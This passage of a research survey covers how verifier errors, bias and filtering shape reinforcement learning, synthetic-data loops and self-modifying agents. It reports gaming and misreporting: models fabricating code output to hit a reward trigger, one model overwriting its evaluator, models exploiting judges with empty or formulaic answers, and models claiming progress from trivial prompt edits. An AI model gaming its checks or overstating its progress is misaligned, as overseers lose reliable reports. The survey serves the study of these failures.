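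Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced both outcomes by adding errors to a perfect checker. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums with long decimals. The models got about 20% right at first and about 90% after training with the perfect checker. Random errors mostly just delayed learning. A checker that rejected every answer in English also mostly just delayed it, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo got past the language detector by repeating English words.

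Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. In one version, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports final accuracies of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but to get "python" into its answers, the model started writing code and making up the output.

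Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the outputs that contain the trigger. When a trigger was common, it tended to cause a plateau if its conditional advantage was positive and a collapse if it was negative. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually died out.

They also tested a checker that accepted answers close to the right one. When they halved the accepted range so that only errors on one side passed, the initial false-positive rate fell but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. All the rewarded errors now pushed the model in the same direction. The triggers were artificial and the task was simple arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real verifiers have such weaknesses. It does show that a verifier's average error rate before training is a poor guide to how training with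 that verifier will turn out.

### How much random noise training tolerates

For random errors, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, prove that a threshold exists. They model GRPO on a single prompt, with u as the probability of a wrong answer:

du/dt = −η · (J/σ) · u²(1 − u)²

where J = TPR − FPR, η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. The verifier with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 has a J of 0.6. Noise therefore changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J stays positive and the model sometimes gives a right answer to begin with.

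Their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems showed the same boundary at J = 0. But training runs are finite, so slower learning can still produce a worse model. At J = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise.

The equation may explain why false positives do more harm here. If 85% of answers are wrong, a model learns about a third faster with a verifier that has a 10% false positive rate and a 60% false negative rate than with one that has the two rates swapped, because σ is smaller. Gupta and Joshi add that with a KL penalty, performance settles at a level that depends on J, so even unlimited training may not make up for the verifier's errors.

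Random rewards are hard for the theory to explain. They have a J of zero, yet Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about whether Qwen's gain came from the training algorithm, test problems in its earlier training data, or something else.

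Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise in the test results a model can tolerate during training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and reversed all the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. Without noise, the model averaged 0.890 on 90 held-out problems late in training. It lost less than one point with up to 20% of groups reversed and about two points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%.

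Gupta and Joshi's survey gives the tolerable noise rate from this work as 15%, but neither 15% nor 20% is a firm threshold. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing whole groups is also a mild form of noise. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so at rates below 50% it only shrinks the average update. Reversing single answers can change the ranking within a group. At a noise rate of 10%, the final score was 0.883 when whole groups were reversed, 0.863 for single answers and 0.852 for single test results.

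Rad and colleagues' theorem and Plesner and colleagues' noise experiments both assume that the set of problems is fixed and that the model can't change the verifier's error rate by changing how it answers. Self-play changes the set of problems, so a figure like 15% doesn't carry over to its data gates.

Plesner and colleagues broke the second assumption by replacing the tests with a model that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. These were single runs, but the second run looks much more like the repeated mistake in the table than like random noise.

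Wrong answer keys are another lasting source of error, because a problem gets the same wrong label every time. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that the model can produce from those it can't. If the model never produces the wrong label, all its attempts score zero and the problem drops out of training. If it sometimes does, training reinforces the mistake.

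*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) took its wrong labels from the model's own errors. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. Five newer training algorithms were no more robust than GRPO.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some true labels with the model's most common wrong answer. Most models tolerated 30% wrong labels. Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with up to 70%, but Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems. The tolerable share of wrong labels therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

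### A biased verifier helps first and hurts later

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, work out what happens when a verifier is consistently off in one direction. They use linear regression, where the model has to estimate the coefficients θ\* in

y = xᵀθ\* + noise

from examples of inputs x and outputs y. The verifier has its own idea of the coefficients, θ_c, which the paper calls its knowledge center. The distance between θ_c and θ\* is the verifier's bias. It accepts an example if

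|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where r sets how strict it is and σ_c allows for noise. It only ever answers yes or no, and never reveals θ_c.

In each round, the model generates outputs from its current estimate, the verifier discards those too far from θ_c's predictions, and the model fits a new estimate to the rest. The remaining outputs are closer to those predictions than the full set was, so the new estimate moves towards θ_c.

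This can improve the model even if θ_c is wrong, because the reduction in variance can outweigh the added bias. Suppose the truth is 1.0 and the verifier's centre, θ_c, is 0.9. Estimates from small real datasets scatter around 1.0 with a variance of 0.04. If one round halves every estimate's distance from 0.9, the estimates scatter around 0.95 with a variance of 0.01. The squared bias adds 0.0025, so the mean squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.0125. This ignores the noise from sampling the synthetic data, which shrinks as the model generates more data.

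Over many rounds, Yi and colleagues prove that

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + sampling noise

with ρ below 1. If the synthetic datasets keep growing, the noise term vanishes and the estimate converges on θ_c. Without a verifier, nothing pulls the estimate anywhere, so larger datasets can limit the damage but can't improve the model.

To see the danger, follow one estimate that starts at 1.3, with the same truth and the same centre:

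| Round | Estimate | Distance from the verifier's centre | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

The estimate reaches the true value in round two and then moves past it, because the verifier can't detect when the estimate is correct. A stricter verifier would only make the estimate converge to 0.9 in fewer rounds.

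Even so, the final error of 0.1 is a third of what the model started with. A better model, starting at 1.05, would end with twice its original error. The same verifier can therefore improve a weak model and make a strong one worse. Yi and colleagues' main claim, that an external verifier prevents collapse, needs the same qualification. They define collapse as ending with a larger error than at the start, and a verifier with a large enough bias causes this.

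The theory requires a correctly specified linear model and inputs arranged to simplify the proof. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) relaxes the second condition by drawing inputs from the task the model will face.

Yi and colleagues also tried the loop on images. They trained a variational autoencoder on just 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. A separate network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, picked the most realistic 10% of images for each digit.

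Fréchet inception distance measures image quality by comparing generated images with real ones, and lower scores are better. The best filtered model reached 21.17, fairly close to the 17.56 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. But the verifier had been trained on the same images, so the loop was passing information from them to the model. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, quality plateaued early or declined, and without a filter it fell badly.

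The text experiment used SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter language model, to summarise news articles over 15 rounds. Each round kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while unfiltered training left them roughly where they began. But the filter had access to the reference summaries and used the same measure as the final test. The experiment therefore shows that good filtering helps a language model, but it does not test the more worrying prediction for text, that a biased verifier eventually moves the model away from the truth.

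### How good the filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask how many wrong labels a filter can cope with in one round. In their theory, a model labels examples as one of two classes and gets a fraction p of them wrong. The verifier keeps correct examples with probability φ and incorrect ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on what is left becomes perfect if p is below

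p\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything backwards if p is above it. The formula is less mysterious than it looks. The filter keeps (1 − p)φ correct examples for every pψ incorrect ones, and p\* is the point where the two are equal. With acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the threshold is 75% wrong labels. With no filter, it is 50%.

The jump from perfect to useless depends on unlimited data and only two classes, but the threshold was still useful for ranking filters in practice. Feng and colleagues trained a transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, and 20.2% of its predictions came within 1% of the truth. New models trained on up to 10 million of its unfiltered predictions did worse than the original, but a perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy.

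Filtering began to help at a p\* of about 0.65, when the filter kept every good prediction and just over half of the bad ones. Feng and colleagues consider this close to what the theory predicts, but under the formula, a model with 80% bad predictions needs a filter that passes fewer than a quarter of the bad ones. One likely reason for the difference is that many "bad" predictions were near misses, as 67% of all predictions came within 2% of the truth.

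Their other experiment suggests that a verifier shouldn't be chosen by its general ability. Llama-2-7B wrote summaries of news articles, and three methods were used to choose which ones to train on. Choosing those most similar to human summaries worked best, as expected. Choosing those to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability also produced a better model than the original. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, yet training on its choices worked about as well as training on a random selection.

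Feng and colleagues think Llama-2 picked examples that were easy to learn from, and that Llama-3's judgements related poorly to the kinds of summary Llama-2 writes. The measured p\* predicted this ranking, so estimating it before training is useful, though this requires some trusted references. These results cover only one round, and a filter that passes the test once may fail it after the model has changed.

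### Selecting what people prefer

A verifier can also narrow the model even if it makes no errors. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people choose their favourite from a few outputs and the next model trains on those choices. Image generators such as Midjourney let users choose among four versions of a picture in much the same way, and users' picks have already ended up in public datasets.

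If a person sees K outputs and output x has reward r(x), they pick x with probability

exp(r(x)) / (sum of exp(r) over all K outputs)

When K is very large, one round multiplies each output's probability by exp(r) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the reweighting formula for reinforcement learning with β = 1, even though the loop has no explicit reward or reinforcement learning algorithm. A small K limits how much each round can change the model, because no output can become more than K times as likely in one round.

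Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of exp(r), where r is the reward, by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). The average therefore keeps rising until the variance is gone. The model then produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the original model did.

Suppose 60% of a model's pictures have a reward of 0, 39% have a reward of 1 and 1% have a reward of 2. With large K, the pictures with a reward of 2 make up 58% of the output after four rounds and 91% after six. The pictures with a reward of 1 disappear, even though people may have liked them almost as much. The model still loses variety, although without selection the rare outputs would have been the first to disappear.

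Adding real data in every round keeps the model within a bounded KL divergence of the best possible distribution, and the average reward still ends up higher than at the start. But the proof assumes that human preferences are fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models people whose tastes shift as they see more of the model's output. The training loop can then distort their preferences as well as reduce diversity, so human verifiers aren't necessarily a stable reference point.

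### Can a model's own confidence replace the outside check?

In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can avoid collapse just by filtering its outputs by its own confidence, which seems to make an outside verifier unnecessary. Without this filtering, in their analysis, errors grow exponentially when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs, unless it gets enough real data. The result covers finite samples and training with no real data, and it assumes no external validation. For language models, the paper sets out conditions under which training stays stable.

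This result is stronger than the experiments on confidence rewards would suggest, since He and colleagues found that those rewards either broke down or brought little improvement. It is still worth taking seriously because filters and rewards work differently. A filter can remove improbable nonsense, the kind of error that accumulated in the unfiltered Wikipedia experiment, before the next model learns it. A confidence reward keeps pushing the model to be more confident, even when there is no nonsense left to remove.

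The two findings also concern different goals. Fu and colleagues claim stability without loss of performance, while confidence rewards are meant to improve a model. Holding quality steady is much easier because the model only has to avoid learning new mistakes, not identify the ones it already makes.

No confidence filter can protect every model because, like a majority vote, it removes the right answer whenever the model favours a wrong one. Any guarantee must therefore either exclude such cases or count losing the right answer as acceptable.

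The closest experiments had mixed results. Llama-2 improved by selecting from its own summaries, but the articles were ones it hadn't trained on, so they added new information. When the eigenvalue model chose among 50 candidate predictions by the probability it gave each one, 19.2% of its choices were accurate, compared with 20.2% without selection and 60.4% with perfect selection. Filtering by perplexity didn't help in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments either.

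So the theorem doesn't really conflict with the evidence on confidence rewards. It supports using confidence to slow or stop deterioration where confidence is a fair guide to quality, but it gives no reason to expect a model can keep improving this way.

### What different verifiers miss

In practice, developers have to choose among verifiers that fail in different ways. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a recent measurement for most of them:

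| Verifier | Main weakness | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement may be wrong | An audit of five Lean benchmarks listed 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven |
| Test suite | Tests can be thin or easy to game | An attacker got a known wrong fix past the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks |
| Model judge | Judges share biases | Nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent ones |
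| People | Checking everything costs too much | Buying labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse, but only with careful targeting |

Proof checkers have the smallest problem, but it is easy to overlook. Some formal statements in the audit were true for trivial reasons, and others were impossible to prove. The risk grows when a model writes the formal statements. In one system that translated ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them, 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct.

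Answer keys mostly err by rejecting right answers. On maths, Gupta and Joshi cite rule-based checkers that are almost never wrong when they accept an answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. On science questions, the checkers reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. As in Egashira and colleagues' experiment, these errors mainly slow learning, because the model can learn to write answers in the expected form.

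Tests err in the other direction, but the damage they do in training varies widely. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with ordinary Python tests that passed some wrong programs. The share of wrong programs among those rewarded didn't grow, which fits Rad and colleagues' prediction for a positive J. Accuracy on held-out problems didn't fall either.

Still, close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few tasks that the researchers could identify beforehand. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the problem. Having a language model write the new tests may not help, since 62% of such tests in another study rejected the correct solution.

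The outcome is very different if the model can edit the tests. In one experiment in the survey, Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts, so the evaluator's accuracy on genuine answers no longer mattered. The model solved only 1.2% of the coding problems.

Adding more model judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 98% of the time. But if the average correlation between their errors were about 0.44, their nine votes would be equivalent to only two independent ones, by the standard formula for correlated measurements.

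A model can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve answers starting with phrases that sound like reasoning. After training against it, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Another judge could be fooled by empty answers, and 5 of 10 training runs on maths collapsed, mostly into writing nothing. Fine-tuning the judges on the tricks the researchers had found prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. A new search still found tricks that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

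A judge may also miss a larger share of wrong answers simply because the model gets better. In one test, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, although neither model had been trained to fool it.

People can notice a badly stated theorem or a program that cheats, but they make mistakes too. In one sample of database problems, 62% had annotation errors. More importantly, a training run may produce millions of answers, of which people can check only a small fraction. In the labelling experiment in the table, labelling randomly chosen problems didn't prevent collapse, even with the same number of labels.

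How often a loop needs a reliable check also depends on what it has to correct. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty checker and the perfect one. Using the perfect checker every tenth step was enough to turn plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger but learned to give the right answer along with it.

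## Loops that revise prompts and programs instead of weights

Most of the loops described so far change the model's weights at the end of each round. A loop can instead leave the weights alone and revise something the model has written, such as an answer, its own instructions or the program that runs it. Model collapse can't occur without training, and people can read every version and go back to an earlier one.

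The loop can still converge prematurely, because each version usually starts from the last. Suppose a program scores 50 on a test. One change lowers the score to 45, another lowers it to 48, and the two together raise it to 60. A loop that keeps only higher-scoring versions rejects both changes and stays at 50.

### Revising an answer

The simplest method is to ask a model to review its answer and write a better one. Suppose each review corrects a fraction f of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction s of the right ones. Accuracy a then follows

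aₜ₊₁ = (1 − s)aₜ + f(1 − aₜ)

and settles at f/(f + s). With f = 20% and s = 10%, it settles at 67%. A model that starts at 40% rises to 48% after one review, but a model that starts at 80% falls to 76%, even though a review is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Real rates won't stay constant, but this shows how the same habit of revising can help a weak model and hurt a strong one.

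According to Chen and colleagues, an influential early study by Huang et al. (not the group that studied sharpening) found that models mostly couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, levelled off after a few iterations.

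Newer studies report more mixed results. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models could recover from errors planted in their reasoning, even without special training in reasoning. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-correction keeps some value when the model can recheck explicit requirements, but less when the reasoning is open-ended. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) also tests reasoning models, which have already deliberated before the extra revision.

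Repeated revision tends to converge. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found this across several tasks and kinds of model, and attributes it to falling uncertainty. As with confidence rewards, the stable answer can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, with nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It did less for faithfulness to the original, and it pulled the text towards what the revising model would have written anyway, an effect much like sharpening but without any training.

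### Revising a system prompt

A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models write and rewrite their own system prompts. Each model began with an empty prompt. In every round, it drafted a new version, held test conversations with a copy of itself that used the draft, and either adopted the draft, rejected it or declared that no further change would help.

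Some runs had no assigned goal, some asked the model to make itself happier, and some asked it to make itself better, with "better" left undefined. Each model had three runs of each kind, normally with a limit of 20 revisions. The table counts the runs in which the model chose to stop:

| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 of 9 |
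| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 9 |

Stroganov uses "convergence" to mean stopping, a narrower sense than elsewhere in this subject. The Claude models usually stopped within a few revisions. They rejected about 70% of their own drafts, whereas GPT-4o rejected under 4%.

Models that kept revising weren't necessarily exploring new ideas. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 revisions. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of the run, and about 30% of its distinct words were new each time, but many of the changes only swapped one adjective for another. Grok-4 tended to add a word or two and describe the result as a real advance. When asked to become happier, Gemini-3 Pro invented characters such as the Weaver and the Gardener, each of which criticised the one before. In one run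 it returned to the same few characters every four or five revisions.

Stroganov then tested whether the adopted changes in the "better" runs had made any difference. The model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and the new one, then judged the two answers without labels showing which prompt had produced each. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when their order was reversed. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available for this test.

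| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

So GPT-4o had plateaued while still reporting progress, and GPT-5.1's revisions more often made it worse. Most of the Claude models' wins came from the first revision. It was unclear whether even a first prompt helped, since across the five models it beat no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

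Noise is part of the problem. If a new prompt is no better than the old one, a single test conversation will still make it look better about half the time, so 20 useless revisions would produce around ten apparent improvements. Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and explanations from the "better" runs and found none in which a model considered that an apparent improvement might be noise.

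The starting model also had a lasting influence. Runs of the same model ended with modestly more similar stated values than runs of different models did. For all five models Stroganov could still test, the final prompts were closest to the values the same model expressed when simply asked.

Each condition had three runs, so one different outcome changes a rate by 33 percentage points. Each model judged its own answers without an outside benchmark, so the study can't show whether the Claude models stopped at the right time or too early. The providers' hidden instructions may account for some of the differences, and an outside limit on text length ended Grok-4's three "better" runs. Stroganov discloses Claude's help in writing the paper as a possible source of bias.

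### An archive of self-modifying agents

Programs are easier to test than prompts, and a loop can keep many of them at once. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied this to a coding agent, meaning a language model together with the code that gives it tools and a way of working. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version replaces the proof with a test:

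1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A language model reads the parent's test logs and suggests a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + exp(−10(a − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

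where a is the agent's score as a fraction of tasks solved and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. In the opening example, an archive would keep the program that scored 45, and a later round could add the second change and reach 60.

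Over 80 iterations, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The underlying language models stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues also tried versions that chose parents differently, and one in which the original agent made all the modifications:

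| Version | Parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | Newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy | Best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | Any in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Full system | Any in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The archive accounts for only part of the difference between 23% and 50%. The version without an archive also stopped using test scores to choose parents, so it built on the newest agent even when that agent was worse. The greedy version, which always builds on the best agent, is a better comparison because it still uses the scores. On SWE-bench, building on the best agent instead of the newest accounts for about 17 of the 27 points, and also using other agents as parents accounts for the remaining 10. On Polyglot, these changes account for 16 and 8 points, respectively.

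The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent is also direct evidence that weaker agents were useful. It includes two agents that scored below their parents, and a greedy search would have passed over both. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its eight-point lead over the greedy version probably isn't luck, if the greedy version's scores vary about as little.

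The gains are smaller on tasks outside the search. The best agent scored 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 38.0% on the 50 tasks that helped select it, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Selection had therefore inflated the best agent's score on the 50 tasks. The Polyglot agent's improvements also raised two other models' scores by only 1.2 and 1.3 points. In the same kind of test, however, the SWE-bench agent's improvements raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

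### Successors that also change how they improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that suggests new features. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let the agent rewrite that procedure too, and tested the result outside coding. The tasks included predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing the reward for training a simulated four-legged robot.

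Each version ran five times with the same evaluation, and the scores here are medians on held-out tests. On paper review, the full system scored 0.71 and the version without an archive scored 0. On the robot task, they scored 0.37 and 0.12.

The zero on paper review overstates the failure, because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its verdict in the required format. A median of zero means that at least three of the five runs without an archive never fixed this formatting problem. The archive may therefore have helped mainly by letting the system recover from broken versions. As in the earlier study, the version without an archive always built on the newest agent, so this comparison also can't separate the effect of losing alternatives from the effect of losing selection.

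Other successors judge potential parents differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. An agent with a mediocre score can survive if it tends to produce good descendants. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which goes further by letting the evaluators change along with the agents, within limited periods meant to keep the scores stable. They point out that even the most sophisticated systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, depend on outside benchmarks and criteria that people designed.

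### AlphaEvolve and separate populations

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses a language model to rewrite programs and automatic evaluators to score them. It searches for answers to a given problem and doesn't modify itself. One problem is to fit 26 circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. A program proposes the centres and radii, and the evaluator checks that no circles overlap or cross the edge, then adds up the radii. The check is simple and nearly impossible to dispute, so the main risk is that the search gets stuck.

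Related systems guard against premature convergence by running several populations, called islands. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), each island evolves separately and periodically sends its best programs to others. If a single search has a 60% chance of getting stuck, five independent searches will all get stuck only about 8% of the time, but if they split the same budget, each gets a fifth of it. Frequent exchange spreads good ideas but also makes the islands more alike.

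*Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) adapted AlphaEvolve to shorten prompts and used six islands. Each island kept an archive that sorted programs into 48 cells by their complexity and how much they compressed the text. Programs competed only within their cell, so a long program with a high score couldn't displace a short one that might lead to better programs. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) puts a persistent agent in charge of each island. The agent can run its own experiments, read programs from every island and decide whether to use them.

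An ablation in *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) gives some support for using islands. Without them, the search stalled between iterations 110 and 270 and finished with a score of 0.729. But always choosing the top-scoring programs as parents led to an even lower final score, 0.712.

### Does the archive help when the evaluator stays the same?

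The most careful test is Gupta, Lei and colleagues' *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026). They started with a greedy search that always modifies the best program so far, then added one at a time the parts of OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. They kept the evaluator and the number of generated programs the same for each pair of model and problem. They tested four models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on three mathematical problems and generated more than 3.1 million outputs.

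A larger archive of top programs gave no significant gain by itself, possibly because those programs are often closely related to the best one. Occasionally choosing a parent from the entire history helped on some pairings and hurt on others. The full system, with islands and an archive sorted by type, often did worse than simpler versions. With a fixed budget, each attempt to improve an alternative leaves one fewer for improving the current best program, and whether that helps depends on the problem.

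No method was reliably best, so Gupta and colleagues started several kinds of search, dropped the weak ones early and gave their remaining budget to the others. This beat both picking one method at random and running a fixed mixture. It worked because early progress predicted the final result well, at least on these problems. That won't always be true, as the two dips in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent show.

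Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether a simple search could do as well as a complex one. One of their baselines generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score, and asks for more. For $20 per problem, it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a much more complex system, on six of nine mathematical problems. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine. AlphaEvolve was far ahead on one problem, finding 593 vectors where the baseline found 438, though it probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is rough because that system had only one run per problem.

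Gideoni and colleagues got their most useful result by changing the problem itself. On the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and every method they tested improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then rewrote the problem and its verifier to allow a wider class of functions, and every method they ran reached 0.3482. The earlier limit came from the way people had set up the problem, so no archive could have overcome it. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports a similar result on a different benchmark, where every search architecture tested could reach the same narrow band of scores, from 0.857 to 0.877.

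The model that proposes the changes can also limit progress. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026), a language model designed neural networks for recognising images. When it rewrote the configuration file directly, progress soon stalled. Structured changes that left less of the planning to the model were slower at first but did better later, because the search depended less on the kinds of change the model tended to propose. An archive preserves only alternatives that have been proposed, so it can't make up for a model that keeps suggesting the same kind of change.

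### AI research inside the laboratories

Laboratories now use AI for much of the work of building AI. Chen and colleagues cite an essay in which Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that agents were delegating work to other agents. People still chose which research problems mattered, which Anthropic describes as the main bottleneck. In most of the research that Chen and colleagues surveyed, an automatic signal scores each change, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. They caution that outsiders see only what laboratories choose to publish. They also divide the choice of research direction into judging whether a result is good and deciding what is worth evaluating. Better verifiers, they argue, could help only with the first. People made the decision to rewrite the uncertainty inequality, which was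 of the second kind.

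## Detecting the decline and stopping in time

If a training loop saves earlier versions of the model, developers can go back to a better one, but only if they notice that the newest version is worse. They can always check the training reward, but they can't detect the decline from that alone.

If the reward is agreement among the model's own answers, it can keep rising while the model settles on wrong answers, as in the run that ended with the model answering "1" to every problem. A correct reward only measures performance on the training problems, and in Yue and colleagues' GRPO run, training accuracy kept climbing long after test accuracy had flattened. In self-play, the problems also change during training. R-Zero's proposer is trained to produce problems on which half of the solver's answers agree, so the solver's average reward can stay near one half whether or not the solver is improving.

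Comparing the reward with actual accuracy is more useful. In Pu and colleagues' leaky-gate runs, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training data widened well before test accuracy fell much. But both this comparison and He and colleagues' Model Collapse Step require some true answers.

### What other measurements can reveal

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
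| pass@1 on a held-out labelled test | Falling accuracy on the training task | Loss of rare solutions, damage to other skills |
| pass@k on the same test | Loss of solutions that the model seldom finds | Lucky guesses can hide the loss, and a small k misses rare solutions |
| Entropy | Narrowing of the model's choices | Whether the model is dropping right answers or wrong ones |
| Similarity among outputs | Repetition and templates | One method in many wordings, or varied nonsense |
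| Tests on other tasks | Damage outside the training task | A collapse confined to the training task |

Entropy is a popular early warning because it often falls before performance does. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) repeatedly trained small models on children's stories the models had generated, and measured entropy on a fixed set of examples. Across five runs, the median warning came in generation 4, usually because entropy had halved. Perplexity passed five times its lowest value in generation 6, after the warning in every run.

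Halved entropy was a less reliable warning sign when Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Without real data, the warning would have come late, because perplexity had already doubled from its low of 23 when entropy first dropped below half its starting value in generation 4. With 10% real data, it would have been a false alarm, because entropy dropped below half in generation 2 but later recovered, and perplexity never rose above 34.

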